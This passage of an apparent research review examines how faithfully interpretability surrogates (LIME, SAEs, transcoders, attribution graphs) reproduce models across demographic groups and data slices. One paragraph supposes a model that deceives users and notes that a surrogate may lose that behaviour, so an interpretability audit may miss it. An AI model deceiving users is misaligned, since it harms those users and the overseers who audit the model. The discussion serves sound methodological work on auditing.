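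Neither study directly tested unequal information. Mhasawade and colleagues left out a feature that affected the outcome, and the gap for a neural network rose from 0.27 to 1.55 points as that feature's effect grew, but the effect was the same in both groups. Balagopalan and colleagues kept only the intensive-care features that carried almost no information about a patient's sex. This lowered the accuracy gaps to between 0 and 0.6 points, although the tree's AUROC gap still reached 6.6 points. Their test addressed whether features reveal a patient's sex, not how much information they carry about patients of each sex.

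The results on real data are harder to interpret. For income predictions from logistic regression, with equal numbers of men and women in training, Mhasawade and colleagues report gaps of 1.1 to 1.4 points in one experiment and 4.6 to 6.3 points in another that appears to use the same setup.

### Training for equal fidelity

To make LIME fairer, Balagopalan and colleagues used Just Train Twice. They fitted LIME's linear model once, found the altered copies that it misclassified, gave those copies more weight and fitted it again. The method needs no group labels during fitting, which helps because the altered copies don't belong to real people. They chose the settings that gave the worst-served group the highest fidelity.

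When the original model was a neural network, this reduced the AUROC gap on three of the four datasets but had no effect on the reoffending data. The reduction was statistically significant only on the income data, at a lenient 10% level, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Rebalancing the decision trees' training data looked promising for the intensive-care neural network but substantially increased the gap for the logistic regression on the same data.

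Changing the original model instead gave mixed results. When Balagopalan and colleagues balanced the groups in the law-school network's training data, LIME's maximum accuracy gap fell from 21.4 to 12.6 points, but the decision tree's rose from 11.5 to 17.4. They also trained a fairer network, using a second model that predicted each student's race from the network's predictions, and the tree's mean accuracy gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the original network was trained on equal numbers of passes and fails and the fairer one wasn't. When the original was trained without that balancing, the tree's gap was already only 3.9 points. The fairer network was also much worse at predicting who would pass, with an AUROC of 62% instead of 83%. Changing the original also doesn't help someone who wants to understand a model already in use.

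A surrogate can have a smaller fidelity gap between groups and still be worse for everyone. For example, a surrogate with 80% fidelity for both groups has no gap, but its fidelity is lower for each group than that of a surrogate with 95% and 85%. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest it may be better to choose the surrogate with the highest fidelity for its worst-served group.

### What unequal fidelity does to decisions

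Suppose a model is right about 90% of men and 90% of women, but its surrogate agrees with it for 95% of men and only 80% of women. Comparing the model's accuracy across the two groups would not reveal this difference in fidelity. A doctor or loan officer who relies on the surrogate to understand the model would be misinformed about the model's prediction for one woman in five, compared with one man in twenty.

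Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) give a medical example in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*. A diagnostic model relies on irrelevant details such as the hospital's name. Its explanations reveal this reliance for male patients, so doctors use their own judgement. For female patients, the explanations wrongly list fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls it double jeopardy when the people most exposed to discriminatory medical predictions also get the least reliable explanations.

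Balagopalan and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the harm by simulating a law-school admissions officer. When the model is right, the officer decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% with a poor one. When the model is wrong, the figures are 65.0% and 68%. If the model is 90% accurate for both sexes, but explanations are good for everyone in one group and for only 70% of the other, the officer is right about 90.0% of the first group and 89.4% of the second. The effect per person is small, but with over 60,000 applicants a year, Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that it would lead to more than 200 wrong decisions.

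In the simulation, a good explanation makes the officer more likely to accept a wrong prediction, whereas in Dai and colleagues' example it exposes the error. An explanation can expose an error if it reveals a reason that the reader recognizes as bad, such as the hospital's name, but if the reasons look sensible, it may only make the prediction more convincing. The simulation doesn't establish which happens more often in practice, because its figures for good explanations come from an experiment with beer reviews and those for poor ones are largely assumptions.

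Surrogates can also mislead people who check a model for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues show this with the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions. If $\bar\epsilon_1$ and $\bar\epsilon_0$ are the averages of the surrogate's prediction minus the original's in each group, then

$$\text{DP}_{\text{surrogate}} = \text{DP}_{\text{original}} + \bar\epsilon_1 - \bar\epsilon_0.$$

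For example, suppose an original model recommends hiring with a probability of 0.70 for every man and 0.60 for every woman, while the surrogate gives 0.66 and 0.65. The average errors are −0.04 and +0.05, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1. Yet the KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats for men and 0.005 for women. Fidelity by this measure is high and nearly equal for both groups, but the surrogate has lost almost all the discrimination an auditor would look for.

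### Evidence from language models

Most tests on language models concern feature attributions, which score how much each input word or feature contributed to a prediction. Dai and colleagues compared six attribution methods on three tabular datasets. They measured fidelity by adding noise to all but the five features that the explanation ranked highest and recording how much the prediction changed. The change differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 cases, 7 of them with neural networks. Across all their quality measures, 30 of 162 tests were significant, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Each test compared only five runs per group, which can't give a p-value much below 0.008, so no single result would remain significant after Holm's correction for 162 tests.

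Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended this work to five small language models, including BERT and GPT-2. One dataset consists of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". One of their faithfulness measures is how far the model's confidence falls when the words marked as important in the explanation are removed. Across three datasets and all quality measures, 72.4% of 5,040 combinations showed a significant difference between male and female inputs, and 54.8% had an effect size of at least 0.2 standard deviations. The differences persisted when BERT and GPT-2 were trained from scratch on the balanced pairs alone.

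Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the gap. The models could also produce it, even if the explanations described them perfectly. The task in the sentence pairs is to identify the gender, and a model could learn to answer "female" when it finds a female word and "male" otherwise. Removing "she" would then change the answer, but removing "he" would not. Consistent with this, different explanation methods often favoured the same gender on a given model.

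Newer research still hasn't applied these tests to sparse surrogates. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the verbal justifications that language models give for decisions about different groups, but its faithfulness score can't distinguish well-grounded justifications from uniformly vague ones. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses an SAE to look for bias in a system that grades the speech of language learners. The paper chooses the SAE's settings partly by reconstruction error, and measuring that error separately for each group of speakers would show whether the SAE represents some groups worse than others.

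No one seems to have published measurements of fidelity gaps between demographic groups for SAEs, transcoders or CLTs in language models. We can't estimate the size of such gaps from the tabular results, because those surrogates copy predictions made from a few dozen features, not a network's internal activations. The SAE that lacked a clear refusal feature is a reason to expect some gaps, since features for a dialect that is rare in the training text could be missing for the same reason. Dhaini and colleagues' sentence pairs would make a simple first test. A researcher could splice in the surrogate on both versions of each sentence and compare the KL, then check whether swapping "he" for "she" changes the surrogate's predictions as much as the original's.

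## Which slices a given conclusion depends on

A surrogate has to be faithful on the inputs that a conclusion covers. Suppose a researcher traces how a model completes "The capital of France is" and finds that a feature for France activates a feature for Paris. The surrogate has to be accurate on that prompt and on the altered prompts that test the explanation, but its accuracy on Python code doesn't matter. If the researcher changes "France" to "Italy" and the surrogate reconstructs the model's activations badly on the new prompt, its features there are poor evidence about the original model.

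A claim about a capability, such as "the model recalls capitals by first activating the country", covers every country, every ordinary way of asking, and the questions that the model gets wrong. Ten traced prompts can suggest such a claim but can't support it, because researchers tend to pick famous countries, and a surrogate's features probably cover those countries better too. The fidelity check should sample the whole task and report fidelity for each part separately. If the claim is about how the model treats people, those parts should include groups of people.

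Someone who has checked a surrogate only in English can either test other languages or limit the claim to English, which is sometimes easier. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most research on language processing studies English-centric models, often trained on data that is at least 90% English, yet describes its findings as being about language models in general. They want researchers to choose explicitly which kinds of variation matter for a question and then test them.

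Claims that a model lacks a behaviour are the hardest to support. If a researcher searches a surrogate for signs of a rare behaviour, such as deceiving users, and finds none, the original may not behave that way, or the surrogate may have lost the behaviour. A good score on ordinary text can't distinguish these two cases. The surrogate has to be tested on rare and unfamiliar inputs, including some on which the original shows the behaviour or something close to it. Suppose the surrogate reproduces the behaviour on only 40% of those. If the search includes three other prompts on which the original misbehaves, there is a 22% chance (0.6³) that the surrogate will miss all three. The SAE that lacked a clear refusal feature had good average scores but would probably have failed a check like this.

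### Two formal statements

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate and defines an interpretability task by three choices. These are a distribution $\mu$ of queries that the explanation should answer, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The score of an explanation $e$ is its average error:

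$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{original's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big].$$

A query can be about the network's ordinary behaviour or about its output under an intervention, such as setting one activation to zero. Every query also has an input distribution, such as arithmetic prompts. A published delta loss is therefore a result for one particular task, where the query is next-token prediction and the inputs are pretraining text. Citing it to support a claim about refusals is an example of what the paper calls an estimand/claim mismatch, in which the quantity measured isn't the one the claim is about.

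In this framework, a small slice can also make it harder to tell explanations apart. In the paper's example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A, a circuit with only B, and a circuit with both all give the right output for both inputs. We have to intervene to tell them apart. If the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units passes every such test. As long as some explanation fits perfectly, removing queries cannot reduce the number of explanations that tie for best, and it may increase it. So the narrower the slice, the more the researcher needs interventions to rule out a surrogate that matches the outputs by a different mechanism.

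The paper also recommends comparing scores with those from a network with random weights. Its experiment tested whether the sentiment of film reviews could be read from the activations of BERT, a small language model. Every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) presents a second framework, for a different kind of surrogate. Researchers can't look inside most commercial models, so they study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski and colleagues want fidelity measures that depend on the dataset and the claim, distinguish between pairs of models, and require no more access to the target model than the claim does.

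One study compared 11 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured prediction fidelity as the squared correlation ($r^2$) between two models' log-odds, which measure how strongly each model favours "True" over "False". For attribution fidelity, it deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, recorded how far each model's log-odds moved, and correlated these changes between models. The median over all pairs of models was 0.718 for prediction and 0.451 for attribution. Attribution fidelity fell to 0.168 when single words were deleted instead of sentences. Models that give similar answers therefore often differ in which parts of the text affect those answers.

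Splitting the prompts changes the result:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is True | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is False | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Much of the pooled prediction score comes from the two models giving the same answers, which puts the prompts into two well-separated clusters. Within one cluster, the models agree much less about how confident to be. Part of this drop comes from $r^2$ itself, which falls when the values in a slice are more alike, even if the models disagree by the same amount. The reversal in the last two rows therefore means that the pooled score of 0.718 is poor evidence for a claim about confidence, not that models agree more about reasons than about answers.

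Chlenski and colleagues also looked for prompts on which Qwen 2.5-14B is a good guide to GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, both models relied most on the same sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o's sentence on 63% of the top third, so some of the agreement is easy to get. Ranking the prompts by Qwen's confidence instead didn't help.

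At least 82% of the prompts in the good slice are also ones that Qwen answers True, probably because a passage often states a true answer in one sentence, while a false answer may depend on what the passage leaves out. When one of the six commercially hosted models tested was wrong and Qwen was right, the two picked the same sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. Using Qwen to explain another model's mistakes therefore means relying on the slice where it works worst as a surrogate.

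These figures compare whole language models, so they don't measure how faithful a transcoder is. But researchers could test a transcoder the same way, by deleting a sentence from the prompt and checking whether the original and the replacement model shift by the same amount.

### Exact matching on a single prompt

Surrogate fidelity matters for circuit tracing even though a local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt it was built for. That match is little evidence of fidelity, because it is true by construction. A transcoder that always output zero would also produce an exact local replacement model, with error terms that contained everything the MLPs do. An average over web text is not a good substitute, since it gives little information about how well the surrogate does on one prompt.

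Those error terms are nodes in the attribution graph, the diagram researchers use to explain how the model responds to a prompt. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the output, and each edge shows how much one node adds to another. An error node feeds into later nodes but has no inputs, so researchers cannot trace back past it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore could not trace the refusal features active just before the reply to the scrambled malware request, even though the local replacement model matched the original exactly.

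Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. Let $A_{ts}$ be the share of node $t$'s total input that comes from node $s$, ignoring signs, and let $w_t$ be node $t$'s influence on the output. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\big(1 - \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} A_{ts}\big)}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} \big(A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots\big)_{\text{output},\,s}.$$

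Completeness is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt's tokens without reaching an error node. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for their 18-layer model scores 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, so 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. Per-layer transcoders score 0.78 and 0.37.

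The two surrogates have almost the same completeness, so the gap in replacement must come mostly from path length. If every node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, a path of about 2.2 steps would give a replacement score of 0.61. At 78%, a path of about four steps would give 0.37. A CLT with shorter paths loses less to errors, even if its paths are shorter only because it skips steps that the original model performs.

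Other results also show that these scores need careful interpretation. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph built from all of a model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, although it makes the model no easier to interpret. Zhuo and colleagues report averages over 100 prompts of 0.58 to 0.62 for replacement and 0.89 to 0.90 for completeness, so about 40% of the influence on their prompts, too, starts at errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports both scores by length for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. The scores rise with length, but the paper suggests that this may only be because influence spreads over more features in a longer text.

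Researchers also prune the graphs to make them readable, which removes more of the explanation. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues' default setting leaves 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raises completeness to 0.87. The relevant score for a published explanation is the pruned graph's, with the removed nodes counted as errors.

An exact match also doesn't guarantee correct predictions when someone changes something. Let $y(x)$ be the MLP's output for an input $x$, $\hat{y}(x)$ the transcoder's version, and $x_0$ the input on the traced prompt. The local replacement model outputs $\hat{y}(x) + y(x_0) - \hat{y}(x_0)$, so its error at any other input is

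$$\big[\hat{y}(x) - \hat{y}(x_0)\big] - \big[y(x) - y(x_0)\big].$$

Suppose the MLP doubles its input and the transcoder multiplies it by 1.5. At an input of 1, the MLP gives 2 and the transcoder gives 1.5, so the local replacement model adds an error term of 0.5 to match the MLP exactly. If an intervention lowers the input to 0, the MLP gives 0, but the local replacement model gives 0.5 because the error term stays fixed.

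Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs of 20 prompts by switching off every feature in them. The influence that a graph gave one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. That is good evidence for the rough ordering of effects but not for their size. They also warn that some successful interventions prove little. With attention held fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost certain to appear, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. The informative test is whether the indirect effects occur further along the chain.

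Altered prompts are a harder test than interventions because they can change where the model attends. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer to a feature for option B but didn't show how the model knew that B was right, because that depended on attention. If someone swapped the options, the frozen attention would presumably still point to the second one. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, which is a problem for claims that a mechanism is absent. A feature that usually blocks some behaviour may be missing from the graph because it is off on that prompt.

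For an explanation of a single prompt, the relevant evidence is the graph's scores on that prompt and the results of interventions and of tests on altered versions of the prompt. Extending the explanation to other prompts also requires fidelity scores on those prompts, computed without error terms.

### Choosing among endless slices

Researchers should choose the slices from the claim before measuring anything. Any dataset has endless slices, so another objection is that people can always find one where the surrogate fails or succeeds, depending on which result they want. The slices should cover the properties that matter according to the explanation, as well as those that shouldn't matter but vary within the claim's scope. For example, if an explanation of addition relies on the last digits and carrying, and implies that the text before the sum is irrelevant, then all three deserve a slice,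 but the day of the week on which someone typed the sum doesn't.

Researchers could still choose slices that favour their explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no framework can prevent this, but recommends stating the choice so that readers can judge it. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Researchers can therefore look through the data for unexpected failures, as long as they then test each one on fresh data and correct for the number of slices.

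A claim should be tested on new cases of the kind it is meant to cover, such as other models or other questions. Chlenski and colleagues checked their split between good and bad prompts on five more target models and a second surrogate, and it held for all 12 target-surrogate pairs. This is good evidence that the split isn't specific to Qwen and GPT-4o. But every check used the same BoolQ prompts, so the result is weaker evidence that the split holds for other questions.

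### An illustrative example: adding two-digit numbers

Ameisen and colleagues describe several parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to answer "calc: 36+59=". One finds the last digit from the 6 and the 9, others estimate the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give a final 2. They also mapped each feature's activity over 10,000 sums, but these maps don't show whether the replacement model gives the same answers as the original.

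Suppose a researcher has a CLT for some model and wants to claim that the model adds any two two-digit numbers this way. The results below are invented for illustration. Before the test, the researcher decides that the replacement model, without error terms or frozen attention, should give the same answer as the original at least 90% of the time in every slice. A slice passes if its whole 95% interval is above 90%, fails if the whole interval is below 90%, and is otherwise undecided. With 400 prompts and agreement near 90%, the interval extends about three percentage points either way.

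There are 8,100 such sums, and running all of them in one format would take little compute and leave no sampling error. The researcher samples instead because the claim also covers different wordings. A sum counts as carrying if its last digits add to 10 or more. The rows on late position and altered prompts use only sums without carrying, so carrying can't affect the comparison.

| Slice | Prompts | Agreement | 95% interval | Decision |
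|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carrying, both numbers below 50 | 400 | 98% | 96.1–99.0% | Keep in the claim |
| No carrying, at least one number 50 or above | 400 | 96% | 93.6–97.5% | Keep in the claim |
| Carrying, both numbers below 50 | 400 | 93% | 90.1–95.1% | Keep, but only just |
| Carrying, at least one number 50 or above | 400 | 78% | 73.7–81.8% | Remove from the claim |
| Sum comes after 500 tokens of other text | 400 | 89% | 85.6–91.7% | Undecided |
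| One digit changed, both versions must agree | 400 pairs | 95% | 92.4–96.7% | Altered prompts can test the explanation |
| Last-digit features suppressed | 100 | 61% | 51.2–70.0% | Don't claim to know the steps |

In the last row, agreement means that the local replacement model correctly predicts the original model's answer after the intervention. This is the only row that tests the mechanism directly. A surrogate that failed this test would reproduce many of the model's answers without reliably predicting what the model's parts do. The sample is smaller because each intervention takes more work, but the interval is so far below 90% that a larger sample would be unlikely to change the decision.

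Shrinking the margin to one percentage point for the late position would take about 3,800 prompts. Limiting the claim to short prompts would take less work. The third row would also become undecided if the researcher widened the intervals to allow for testing seven slices.

The CLT does well on sums without carrying and poorly on one particular kind of sum. Overall agreement is 89.5% when the first four slices are weighted by their share of the 8,100 sums. From that number alone, the researcher might conclude that the CLT is slightly too inaccurate for addition in general.

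A claim about the model's mistakes would need another slice, made up of prompts the model gets wrong. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model gets 98.6% of its addition prompts right, so it would get only about six of 400 random sums wrong. The researcher would have to run many more sums to collect enough mistakes, then check whether the surrogate makes the same ones.

The researcher might also find new slices by examining the 88 disagreements in the fourth row. If 72 of them, or 82%, had three-digit answers, that wouldn't explain the disagreements, because 82% of all the sums in the slice have three-digit answers. It would be more informative if 35 of the 88, or 40%, had last digits that add up to exactly 10, as in 86 + 54, because only 20% of all the sums in the slice do. The researcher could then draw 200 new sums of this kind. If the models agreed on 62% of them, with an interval of 55%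 to 68%, the failure would be real. Agreement on these sums in the first sample would have been about 56%. The new estimate is likely to be a little higher because the researcher chose this kind of sum for its low agreement in the first sample.
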